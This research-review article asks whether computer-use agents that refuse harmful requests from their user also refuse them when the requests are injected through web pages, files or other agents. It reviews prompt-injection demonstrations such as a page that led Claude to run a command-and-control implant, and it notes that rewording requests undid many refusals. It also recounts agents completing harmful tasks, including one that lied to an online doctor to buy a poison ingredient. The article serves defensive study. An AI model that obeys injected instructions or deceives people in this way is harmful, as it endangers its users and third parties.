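# Do computer-use agents that refuse harmful requests from their user also refuse the same requests when they are injected?

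## Direct requests, injected requests and what counts as a refusal

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer on someone's behalf. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, and it can often also run commands in a shell, a text interface to the computer's files and programs. People use these agents to fill in forms, install software, organize files or collect information from the web. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both offer this capability to software developers.

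An agent with this much access can do damage, so developers train their models to decline some requests. If a user tells an agent to install a backdoor on a colleague's laptop, the agent should refuse. But an agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails, shared documents and chat messages. Anyone who can add text to one of these can leave a request there for an agent to read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A request that reaches the agent this way is an injected request, and one that the user types into the agent's prompt is a direct request.

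Published figures rarely show whether an agent that refuses a harmful operation when its user requests it also refuses when the request comes from a web page. An agent can fail to carry out an injected request in several different ways, only one of which is a refusal. Many of the operations in these tests are harmful only because the user never asked for them.

### How the agent works

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes the loop in which a computer-use agent works. A developer's program sends the model the user's prompt (in Anthropic's example, a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop) and a list of actions the model can request. The model responds with one or more of them, such as a click at certain coordinates or a new screenshot. The developer's program, rather than the model, performs the actions, ideally on an isolated virtual machine, and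 sends back the results, such as a screenshot or a command's output. The model then requests further actions, and the loop repeats until the model replies with only text. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop.

For injection, it matters where the results of the model's actions go. In Anthropic's sample program, the conversation is a list. At each step, the program adds the model's actions and their results to the list, then sends the whole list to the model again. It sends screenshots as "tool results" inside a new message labeled as coming from the user. After ten steps, the model's input contains one sentence from the user and ten screenshots of whatever was on the screen. Agents that work only inside web pages run the same loop, and Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns the page's contents directly to the model as text.

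An ordinary program keeps its code apart from the data it processes, but a language model chooses its next action based on its whole input, where a sentence from a web page can have exactly the same form as one from the user. The input does label its sources, since a tool result is formatted differently from a typed prompt, but how much weight the model gives those labels depends on its training. Developers do train models to rank instructions by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's guide tells developers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission and to treat web pages, PDFs, emails and tool outputs as untrusted. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions, so the company also runs classifiers, separate programs that scan screenshots for likely injections. When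 a classifier flags one, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user.

### A demonstration from October 2024

The best-known early case came just days after Anthropic released Claude Computer Use in beta. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He set up a command-and-control server, which attackers use to control computers they have taken over, and built a program that connects any computer it runs on to that server. Then he wrote a web page with a request for the agent to download and run the program.

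Rehberger's first versions of the page relied on the shell. Claude ran a command from the page, but the download failed because Claude objected to untrusted addresses and to the command-line download tool. Rehberger then gave the file a harmless name and asked the agent, in one plain sentence, to download it in the browser and launch it. Claude clicked the link. When it didn't find the file in the first folder it checked, it searched the disk, found the file, made it executable and ran it. The computer connected to Rehberger's server a moment later.

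The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote about the demonstration on 25 October and said that Anthropic had warned of exactly this. The warning he had quoted at the product's launch is still in the company's current documentation, almost word for word.

This result is dated, since Anthropic has released many models since then and added the training and classifiers described above. It still shows that the same untrusted page could draw an objection with one wording and full compliance with another. Rehberger reported a handful of tries without counts, and he never typed the same request into the prompt as a user, so his post doesn't show whether Claude would have refused him. The successful version also resembled an ordinary request, because people ask for help downloading and starting support programs every day and nothing on the page identified the file as malware.

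### Refusal, disregard and text that the agent never read

When a run containing an injected request ends without harm, the agent may have refused the request, meaning that it explicitly declined to carry it out. It may instead have disregarded the request, continuing the user's task without acting on it or mentioning it. Or it may never have reached the injected text, in which case the run doesn't show how the agent responds to the request. A test that records only whether harm occurred does not distinguish these three cases.

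*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between refusing an injected instruction and ignoring it. The study tested agents that call functions such as "send email" instead of operating a screen, and used a second model to label each run. A run was labelled a refusal only if the agent recognised the injected instruction as separate from the user's task and rejected it. The instruction was labelled ignored only if no action, output or visible text showed any engagement with it. The headline figures count both as failed attacks.

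A breakdown in *RedTeamCUA* shows how much this can hide. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents on a simulated desktop connected to copies of real web platforms. They read the logs of 50 test cases per agent and sorted the outcomes by hand. Here are the results for three of the agents. Operator was OpenAI's computer-use agent, tested with a simulated user who approved whatever it asked permission for.

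| Agent | Never reached the text | Disregarded it | Said it had detected an injection and held back | Set out to comply but failed | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, every check approved | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Both Claude models carried out the injected request in half the cases. The newer one refused every time it did not comply, but the older one never refused. The older model got lost on the way to the page in 15 of its 25 harmless outcomes. When Liao and colleagues started the agents directly at the injected text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied in all 50 cases, and Operator's rate rose from 42% to 94%. These two results somewhat overstate the attack's success, since the researchers had picked these 50 cases because they had worked best in earlier tests. The increase still shows that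 much of an agent's apparent safety can come from poor navigation.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured the same effect with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 20 scenarios. When the injected text was in the result of the first tool the agent was due to call, the agent followed it in 12 runs, read it without acting on it in 6, and never reached it in 2. When the text was in the second tool's result, the counts were 4, 3 and 13, so the injection's success rate fell from 60% to 20%. Among runs in which the agent reached the text, the rate fell only from 67% (12 of 18) to 57% (4 of 7). Seven runs are too few to be reliable, but they suggest that most of the drop came from agents finishing before they reached the text. Rashidi also puts refusing the injected text and disregarding it in the same category, so we can't tell from his data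 how often the model refused.

Even an agent that stops and gives a reason has not always refused. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, examines runs in which agents halted. Some agents had recognised an injection. Others had believed a fake business rule or error message planted by the attacker, lacked the necessary privileges, or run into a genuine technical fault. This sorting is qualitative, and the paper gives no frequencies for the causes. If the attacker's aim is to block the work, an agent that halts because it believed a planted rule has done what the attacker wanted. Only 14 of the reviewed runs contained an explicit recognition of the injection, and 13 of those came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

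Operator can also pause to ask its user to approve a critical action or to warn of a suspected injection. Across Liao and colleagues' full benchmark, the attack success rate was 7.6% if a pause during the injected operation counted as a failed attack, and 30.9% if the user approved everything. A pause should be counted separately from refusals because it leaves the decision to a person, who may be tired or in a hurry.

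It is also unclear whether an agent should refuse an injected request. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains computer-use agents to refuse when the user's own goal is harmful, but to avoid the hazard and finish the task when the goal is innocent and the hazard lies in the environment. The training reward for the second situation is *r* = *r*<sub>c</sub> × *r*<sub>s</sub>, where *r*<sub>c</sub> grades the user's task from 0 to 1, and *r*<sub>s</sub> is 1 if no step of the run triggered a forbidden event and 0 otherwise. An agent that disregards an injected request and completes the task earns the full reward, whether or not it mentions the request. An agent that abandons a task it could have finished safely gets a lower *r*<sub>c</sub>. OpenAI's guide instead suggests that an agent that sees a likely injection should stop at once, tell the user and ask how to proceed. A low count of refusals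 under injection is therefore a fault under OpenAI's guidance, because the user never learns of the attempt, but not under the paper's reward, provided that the agent disregards the requests it does not refuse.

### Attempts and successes

Studies in this literature mostly report two rates. The attempt rate is the share of test runs in which the agent starts the harmful operation, whether or not it finishes. The attack success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs. Liao and colleagues measured the success rate with scripts that inspect the machine's state afterwards, and the attempt rate by having a language model check the agent's output for signs that it was pursuing the attacker's goal. An agent built on GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the injected goals and completed 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to leak files through a file-sharing site in half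 of the cases with that goal, but never succeeded.

The attempt rate is higher than the success rate mostly because agents lack the skill to finish the harmful tasks they attempt, and a more capable agent that attempted the same tasks would close the gap. The success rate is the right figure for estimating the damage to expect today, but comparing how an agent responds to its user and to a web page requires the attempt rate, because an agent that tries to install malware and clicks the wrong button has not refused.

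"Attempt" has no fixed meaning. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as attempted if the agent goes ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. That is sensible in its experiments, where the instruction in question always comes from the user. With injected text, the same rule would count an agent as attempting an instruction that it ignored without explicitly refusing, so a perfectly safe agent could reach an attempt rate of 100%.

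Liao and colleagues also ran each case three times and counted a success if any run succeeded. By that measure, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 42.9%. They report that 32.5% of cases succeeded at least twice and 21.6% all three times. A case is counted in as many of these three percentages as it had successful runs, so their sum divided by three gives the single-run rate, 32.3%. Comparing the 42.9% with a single-run refusal rate from another study would make injection look about ten points worse than it was.

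### Harmful whoever asks, or harmful without permission

Some operations, such as installing a backdoor, are overtly harmful whoever asks for them. Others, such as deleting a folder, are harmful only if the owner hasn't authorised them, even though the operation on the disk is the same either way.

Deleting files, running code and changing settings mostly belong with the unauthorised operations. Under OpenAI's guide, what the user types counts as valid intent even when the action is high-risk. The agent should ask for confirmation just before it deletes data, runs newly downloaded software or changes security settings, rather than refuse. Liao and colleagues injected goals that included stopping a system service and deleting system files. A system administrator may do either on an ordinary working day, so an agent that carries out such an operation for its user may be following a legitimate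 request.

This can reverse a comparison of the two routes. Sehwag and colleagues placed the same attacker goals in the user's prompt and in tool output. With Claude Opus 4.7, the goals succeeded in 65% to 97% of cases when placed in the prompt and in 0% to 16% when placed in tool output, depending on the domain (office work, messaging, travel, banking). The plainer reading is that the model does what its user tells it and mostly ignores strangers, which is desirable when the goal is something like sending an email. The gap need not mean that the model is safer against web pages than against its own user. Sehwag and colleagues call instructions delivered by the user the dominant attack vector, but that fits only if an attacker can write into the user's messages.

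For unauthorised operations, then, a low refusal rate on direct requests can be correct behaviour and does not show whether a safeguard failed. Refusal rates on direct and injected requests are directly comparable only for overtly harmful operations, because the agent should not act on either request. It is not always clear which operations are overtly harmful. Running an unknown program is overtly harmful only to someone who knows what the program does, and the page in Rehberger's test hid that information from the agent.

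### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher tests an agent on one overtly harmful operation, making the request directly 100 times and injecting it 100 times.

| Invented outcome | Direct request | Injected request |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the request | 0 | 20 |
| Refused | 70 | 5 |
| Disregarded | 0 | 45 |
| Attempted | 30 | 30 |
| Total runs | 100 | 100 |

Refusals fall from 70 to 5, so the agent refuses fourteen times less often when the request comes from a web page. But there are 30 attempts in both columns, so over all runs the agent is equally likely to start the harmful operation by either route.

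Counting only the 80 runs in which the agent read the injected text, the attempt rate is 30 in 80, or 37.5%, which makes injection look somewhat worse than a direct request. Both denominators are legitimate. The rate over all runs describes the risk to a user whose agent navigates as this one does. The rate over exposed runs comes closer to measuring how the agent responds to the text itself, and so to the risk if the agent became better at finding pages. With samples of this size, the difference between 30% and 37.5% is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

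A similar but weaker pattern has appeared in real data. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) tested coding agents on requests for risky operations, first worded plainly and then with wording typical of injection attacks. The rejection rate fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, while attack success barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.3%. However, the injection-style wording was part of the prompt itself, so the experiment changed how the request was phrased but not where it came from.

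A fair comparison has to hold the operation fixed and change only who makes the request or only how it is made. Ding and colleagues saw attack success drop when they turned harmless user instructions into openly malicious ones, but they rewrote the whole instruction to do so. *SEAM* (2026), another benchmark for computer-use agents, moves a single sentence and keeps the test environment byte-for-byte identical. It also compares only the contrast within each benchmark, not absolute rates of harmful action across benchmarks, because the categories of harm differ. The same caution applies to comparing a refusal rate for direct requests from one study with an attack success rate for injections from another.

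For each route, the researchers would then have to report the number of runs and the number in which the agent read the request. Within the latter, they would have to count refusals, disregards, pauses for confirmation, attempts and completed operations separately. All counts would have to be per run, not per best of three. The researchers would also have to say whether a user could properly have asked for the operation. Otherwise, a reader could not tell whether 30 attempts on direct request are 30 failures or 30 cases of the agent doing its job.

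## How often agents refuse harmful requests from their own user

An agent's refusals can carry over to injected requests only if it refuses its own user. AI models mostly refuse harmful requests in chat, but they usually refuse less often when they operate a browser or a computer. The size of the drop depends on the model and, even more, on what the user asks for.

### From chatbot to browser agent

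Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, measured this drop with BrowserART, 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. They took harmful requests of the kind people type into a chatbot and added the details an agent needs to act on them, so a request for a blackmail message became a request to write one and email it to a given address. In 47 tasks, the agent is asked to write harmful text and send or post it. In the other 53, it is asked to do something harmful on a website, such as repeatedly guessing the password to someone else's account. GPT-4o judged 90 of the 100 tasks and counted a task if the agent attempted it, even if it didn't finish.

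Most of the models tested largely kept refusing harmful requests when they ran as browser agents. Six of the eight agents attempted between 10% (Llama 3.1) and 25% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the requests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 22%. The exceptions were GPT-4 Turbo, which attempted 67%, and GPT-4o, which attempted 74% as an agent but 12% as a chatbot. Each agent had completed ten harmless tasks, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of the tasks they didn't attempt.

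However, the researchers easily undid many of these refusals by rewording the requests. The o1-preview agent's total rose from 13 to 63 and the GPT-4o agent's to 98. The Claude 3 Opus agent was the most resistant, with its total rising from 11 to 40.

Some agents also apologised and then carried on. In one log, a user told an o1-preview agent to get past the security question on another person's account. The agent wrote several times that it couldn't help, then clicked on the question to see whether it could switch to one it could answer. An agent keeps running after an apology unless the model or the software stops it, so counting apologies would overstate how often these agents held back.

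Kumar and colleagues tested two possible causes of the drop in refusals. When they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads) in front of the chat requests, only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. When they gave the chat models tools, such as one for sending email, the models refused about as often as before. Whether tools matter is still disputed. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) is subtitled "Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents".

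In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned a chatbot into a web agent one component at a time to find what made the agent more vulnerable. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, and relied mainly on people to rate the responses. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

| Set-up | Clear refusals in 30 runs |
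|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 30 |
| User's request also placed in the system prompt | 28 |
| As above, with the model choosing one action at a time | 22 |
| As above, with a record of earlier actions and pages (the full web agent) | 16 |
| Full web agent, without rewording the user's request | 20 |

OpenHands, the agent software in this test, copies the user's request into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so that the model keeps track of the goal over many steps. It first has a model reword the request, which can make a harmful request sound milder. In the 14 runs without a clear refusal, the full agent went ahead without objecting, and it completed the harmful task in 10 of them. Those 14 runs are the 46.6% in the paper's headline comparison with the chatbot's 0%.

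The ranking of causes is uncertain. There were only ten different requests, so one or two of them could account for a whole step in the table, and the first step is based on two runs. The paper's opening illustration also shows a jailbreaking prefix (text meant to keep a model from refusing) in front of the request, so some requests may have included one. Even if the causes are right, they don't all apply to injection, because injected text doesn't pass through the rewording step or enter the system prompt.

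Chiang and colleagues also ran the agent on real websites instead of imitations. It refused outright in only 3 of 30 runs, and in another 7 it refused but acted anyway. It completed the harmful task only once, because the real pages were harder to use. The completion rate therefore made the agent look much safer than the refusal rate did.

### Harmful tasks on websites

BrowserART didn't pair every harmful task with a harmless one, so when an agent doesn't complete a harmful task, it is hard to tell whether it was unwilling or unable. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) has 250 such pairs, set on working copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. In one pair, the harmful task is to threaten the shop's owner through the contact form, and the harmless task is to thank the owner for a discount. The harmful tasks are split equally among bias, cybercrime,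 harassment, illegal activity and misinformation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.7% of the harmful tasks, according to a GPT-4o judge that looked only for refusals. GPT-4o mini refused 36.5%, GPT-4o 30.2%, Llama 3.2 90B 14% and Qwen2-VL 72B less than 1%. Claude's figure is the unweighted average of 65.3% on 150 tasks that people wrote and 50% on 100 tasks that GPT-4o mini helped to draft. Weighted by the number of tasks, it would be 59.2%.

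Tur and colleagues also report a 64.0% refusal rate for Claude from a second judge, which sorted runs into immediate refusal, later refusal, failed attempt and completion. This judge probably rated only the 150 hand-written tasks, because its 34.7% completion rate for GPT-4o on harmful tasks corresponds to 52 out of 150 but not to a whole number out of 250. If so, the two judges' refusal rates for Claude are nearly the same. Automatic checks of the websites, which covered all 250 tasks, put GPT-4o's completion rate at 22.8%.

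Claude refused 83% of the hand-written harassment tasks but only 50% of the misinformation tasks. GPT-4o refused 47% of the harassment tasks and one of the 30 illegal-activity tasks (3%). Both models refused more often when the request itself contained abusive language than when it asked for an ordinary operation, such as a shop listing, for an illegal purpose.

Human raters found that Claude refused 18.8% of the hand-written tasks immediately and 45.1% only after it had started. Starting the agent partway through, with only the remaining steps in the request, lowered its refusal rate slightly, from 57.7% to 53.7%. But when the researchers took 49 tasks that Claude had refused and gave it the steps one by one, such as opening the forum and then clicking the post button, it completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts.

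### Firewalls, backdoors and system logs

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUAHarm, the benchmark whose operations are closest to those in injection attacks. Its 52 tasks, on a Linux computer, include disabling the firewall, adding a hidden administrator account, deleting the system logs and replacing a standard command with a malicious version. The agent types commands into a terminal, and a script then checks the machine to see, for example, whether the firewall is off. A run counts as a refusal if the task failed because the agent explicitly declined it.

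Tian and colleagues added 52 general harmful requests, such as writing fake news or explaining how to make cocaine. They tested the same models on these requests both as chatbots and as computer-use agents, which had to save their answers in a file. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | General requests refused in chat | General requests refused as an agent | Computer tasks refused as an agent | Computer tasks completed as an agent |
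|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 88 | 56 | 42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96 | 79 | 44 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 37 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 77 | 31 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 69 | 29 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 56 | 10 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 83 | 2 | 90 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 58 | 33 | 2 | 81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 | 65 | 0 | 85 |

For all nine models, refusal rates differed more between general requests and computer tasks than between chat and agent, though Tian and colleagues emphasise the fall from chat to agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly every general request even as an agent, but only about a third of the computer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more general requests as an agent than in chat, but only one of the 52 computer tasks. These models had learned to refuse certain topics, which mostly didn't include operating a computer.

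The agent's instructions probably lowered the refusal rates too. The model was supposed to return only commands or a few control codes, and not to give up easily. A model that follows these instructions to the letter can refuse only by returning the code that means the task can't be done.

Users could have legitimate reasons to request many of the 52 operations. The owner of a computer may want to see the login keys stored on it or correct a revenue figure in a document. Often only the wording makes the request suspicious, as when the user wants the firewall off in order to "bypass security restrictions". When Tian and colleagues rewrote the tasks without the malicious intent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 31% to zero and its completion rate rose from 60% to 83%. The model could therefore do most of what it had refused, and its refusals appear to have depended on the stated purpose.

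The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that newer models are riskier. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 44, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 27. Each model had only one try at each task, so differences of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance.

Completion rates also depend on how the agent controls the computer. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to use screenshots and a mouse instead of the terminal, it completed none of the tasks, down from 54%. Its refusal rate barely changed, from 44% to 42%. Among the other models, refusals rose for some and fell for others, so switching from the terminal to the screen doesn't reliably make an agent more or less likely to refuse.

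### Refusals partway through a run

Most of these models are now one or more generations old. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested newer ones as agents that operate a phone. They wrote 144 tasks based on six laws and regulations and on published enforcement cases, then expanded them into 1,381 variations across 27 commercial apps. In the simplest test, the agent saw the phone's home screen and the request, and the researchers checked whether it refused in its first response. They then ran 50 of the tasks on a real phone, where a person reviewed every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have sent an abusive message.

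| Model | Refused at the first step, 1,381 tasks (%) | Refused during the full run, 50 tasks (%) | Completed in the full run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 37.9 | 76 | 6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5 | 20 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 14 | 86 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 0 | 0 | 78 |

GPT-5.4's refusal rate doubled from the first step to the full run, and the other two commercial models' rates roughly tripled. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, but the 50 full-run tasks were chosen at random. At its first-step rate, GPT-5.4 would refuse about 19 of 50 random tasks, give or take three or four. It refused 38, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. A full run gives the model more opportunities to refuse and shows it more of what the request involves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's late refusals in SafeArena fit the same pattern.

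First-step tests thus understate how often an agent eventually refuses its user. Comparing a first-step refusal rate for direct requests with a full-run rate for injected ones would make injection look less dangerous than it is. Refusing late is also worse than refusing at the first step, because the agent may already have contacted someone or changed something.

The two small open-weight models in the table, which anyone can download and run, never refused, even though they could recognise harm. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl whether the requests were harmful, it identified 68.8% of them, but it still carried out almost all of them as an agent. The researchers link this gap to weaker activity in the neurons they associate with safety.

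Refusals again clustered around openly abusive requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers left out of the 50-task phone test, refused 32.4% of harassment tasks at the first step and 5.9% of false-information tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks. GPT-5.4 was the exception, as it also refused 41.7% of fraud tasks. Models did not always refuse overtly dangerous requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ordered and paid for bomb-making materials when asked. In the run that gave the paper its title, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor, then bought the ingredient for a highly toxic substance. This was a single run, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

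The overall rates depend on a broad definition of misuse, which covers anything that breaks one of the chosen regulations. About 12% of the original tasks fall under "social polarization", which includes arguing against marriage and showing off wealth. A model might reasonably help with some of these, which would count as a failure to refuse.

### Tests of released products

Most of these researchers connected a model to research software, but a released product may have additional safeguards. In October 2025, hCaptcha, a company that makes bot-detection tools, tested five released agents on 20 kinds of abuse, such as resetting another person's password and trying out lists of card numbers. According to hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the agents completed 81 of 89 cases. Claude Computer Use and Manus each completed all 18 of their cases, ChatGPT Atlas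 completed 16 of 19, Gemini Computer Use 14 of 16 and Perplexity Comet 15 of 18. The only final refusals were two by Comet.

The final refusals exclude those that the testers overcame by rephrasing the request and then using basic jailbreaks. The company's table lists 15 of these. Adding Comet's two refusals gives 17 initial refusals in 89 cases, or about 19%, if each entry is a separate case. That is still low, but higher than the report's summary suggests, since it describes agents that attempted nearly everything.

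The table is also inconsistent, because it credits Claude with completing all 18 cases but lists three that it failed to complete only because a feature was missing. Some scenarios depend on whether the user has permission. Atlas reset a password after the tester claimed to have approval, and an honest user might make the same claim. hCaptcha sells a service that detects browser agents and promotes it at the end of the report. Wolffarth (2025), an executive at the company, wrote in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't* that vendors had "no meaningful safeguards in place". The counts suggest that products didn't refuse much more than research agents did, but they are too rough to rank the products.

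### How much refusal there is to transfer

Some agents refuse so few harmful requests from their user that comparing these with injected requests can't show whether injection weakens refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one of Tian and colleagues' 52 computer tasks when they came from its user. Even if it carried out all 52 when they came from a web page, its refusal rate would fall by only two points. The same limit applies to Mistral Large 2 and the open-weight phone agents.

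GPT-5, the Claude models and GPT-5.4 are better subjects because they refused often enough that a drop in refusals would be visible when the requests are injected. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused about half of the harmful computer tasks. They refused harmful writing requests much more often, but someone who plants instructions on a web page is more likely to want to steal files or install software. None of these studies tested a model released after June 2026, so the rates for current agents could be quite different.

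Even a refusal rate of one half may be too high a baseline for injection. Tian and colleagues' requests often stated a harmful purpose, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing altogether once the researchers removed it. An attacker has no reason to state a harmful purpose, and the page that led Claude to run Rehberger's program didn't state one. If a request sounds ordinary and asks for something a user might sensibly want, such as turning off a firewall or deleting logs, an agent may comply whether it comes from the user or an attacker. An agent has more reason to refuse to install a backdoor, provided that it can tell that it is one.

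## Experiments that keep the harmful operation and change the request

Tian and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to perform 52 harmful operations on a computer, and it refused 44% of them. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a desktop agent such requests both directly from the user and through a web page or email, and counts its refusals in each case.

Some experiments come close to this comparison. Two groups gave terminal agents the same request both directly from the user and by injection. Other researchers kept the operation fixed and changed the user's wording or the place where the agent found the injected text. The results at first appear to contradict each other, because one agent carried out far more requests from its user than from a file, while another followed nearly all the instructions it found in an error message.

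### The same text in the prompt and in a file

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It tested a coding agent, which writes and runs programs through a terminal, running on GPT-5.4. Each of the ten coding jobs combined two to five smaller tasks from an existing benchmark, so the agent had to read many kinds of file. For each of seven harmful operations, the researchers put the same text in the project's README (the file that introduces the project), its to-do list, a code file or a data file.

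In an appendix, they also put the text in two places outside the project's files: the end of the user's own prompt, and the description of the tool the agent uses to run commands. The model reads that description along with its instructions. A script then checked whether the operation had taken place. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it had, out of the runs in which the agent read the text.

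| Operation | User's prompt | Tool description | README | To-do list | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all the project's files and save the list | 100 | 100 | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Write a database query that attackers can exploit | 100 | 97 | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file to an accessible place | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write scholarship software that favours some minority groups | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
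| Make the administrator command erase the disk | 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the system's account file | 66 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seventh operation, fetching an attacker's web page and following its instructions, never succeeded from any of the files.

On all six operations, GPT-5.4 complied more often when the text was in the user's prompt than when it was in a file. It deleted the account file, which Linux needs to recognise its users, in two-thirds of the runs with the prompt and in none of the runs with a file. The percentages in the prompt column suggest about 30 runs each, and at that size a gap of 66% to 0% is far too wide to be chance.

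GPT-5.4 seems to have obeyed text in the places where instructions normally appear, regardless of who wrote it. It followed text in the tool description about as readily as text in the prompt, and more readily in the case of the administrator command. This doesn't fit the explanation that the agent trusts its user more than a stranger, because the tool's supplier writes the description, and an attacker who gets a developer to install a tool can put anything there.

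The user in this experiment also made an unusual request, adding one harmful step to the end of an ordinary coding job. The users in Tian and colleagues' test asked only for the harmful operation. For their comparisons across agents, Guo and colleagues used a template worded as an important message from the user, to be dealt with before the main job. If the coding runs used it too, it was believable as a message from the user in the prompt but doubtful in a data file.

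Guo and colleagues count 2.6 times as many successes from the README and to-do list as from code and data files, and they call the differences between places the trust region effect. The README's lead partly reflects what the user asked for. The user's prompt told the agent to look round the project first and read any setup notes and documentation, and a developer who writes this usually wants the agent to follow the setup steps in the README.

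The table records only successes, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 refused. In the third of prompt runs where the account file survived, the agent may have declined or simply not done the extra step. The researchers did sort the failures in a separate test, where agents used functions to send money, forward emails or book hotels. When GPT-5.4 read an injected instruction in that test and didn't carry it out, it explicitly flagged or rejected it 33.2% of the time and ignored it the other 66.8%. Of the injected instructions GPT-4o read but didn't carry out, it ignored 81.3%, tried and failed to carry out 18.0%, and refused 0.7%. It carried out 43.6% of all the injected instructions it read, so it refused only about 0.4% of the total.

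The channel comparison includes only GPT-5.4, and the gap is probably narrower for some other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 67.0% of the injected instructions in the coding files, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.4. Even if Gemini did everything its user asked, its gap between prompt and files would be at most 33 points.

### Malware by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, made a similar comparison with one overtly harmful operation. They gave 18 models a terminal and tried to get each to unpack and launch an encoded malicious program that would give an attacker control of the machine. The instructions reached the model in one of three ways:

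- in the user's prompt, mixed with harmless content
- in a document that the agent retrieved while it worked on a harmless question
- in a message from another agent, which had itself read the poisoned document

Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the program when the request was in the prompt, 15 (83.3%) ran it when the request was in the document, and all 18 ran it when the request came from the other agent.

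Again, more models complied when the request came through the prompt than through the document, but the difference was only two models. The percentages also count models rather than runs, so they don't show how reliably any model complied. The agents had a different system prompt in each of the three set-ups, so the route wasn't the only thing that changed. And because the program was encoded, a model couldn't read it and could only notice that unpacking and launching an unreadable file in the background is suspicious.

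At most one model resisted its user, so the other models had no refusal that could carry over to injected requests. The results for messages between agents are more informative. Three models resisted the poisoned document and one resisted the prompt, but all of them ran the program when another agent passed on the instructions. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents by default. A security team would worry about the one model that resisted its user, because it carried out an overtly harmful operation when the request came from another agent.

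### The same desktop task with an openly malicious instruction

The closest desktop experiment changes what the user says. Ding and colleagues' benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks on a simulated Linux computer, and in each one the user asks for something that sounds harmless. In 159 tasks the danger is already on the screen, for example a fake login page, a gambling site or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141 the agent does the damage itself while following the instruction, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

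Most of these tasks contain no injected command. The clearest exceptions are the 50 pop-up tasks, in which a second model wrote a misleading message to fit what the agent was doing. In some other tasks, an email or a README contains harmful steps, but the user has told the agent to follow them. For example, one user asks the agent to run the command recommended in an email from the IT department, and the command deletes a system file. An attacker chose the command and the user requested it without knowing what it does, so the request falls between a direct and an injected one.

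Each agent tried each task three times, and an attack counted as successful if at least one run led to a harmful result that Ding and colleagues had listed in advance. For example, typing the user's details into a fake login page counts, but just opening the page doesn't. GPT-4o judged the 250 tasks without pop-ups, and its judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with those of human experts 97.6% of the time. The pop-up tasks were scored by where the agent clicked.

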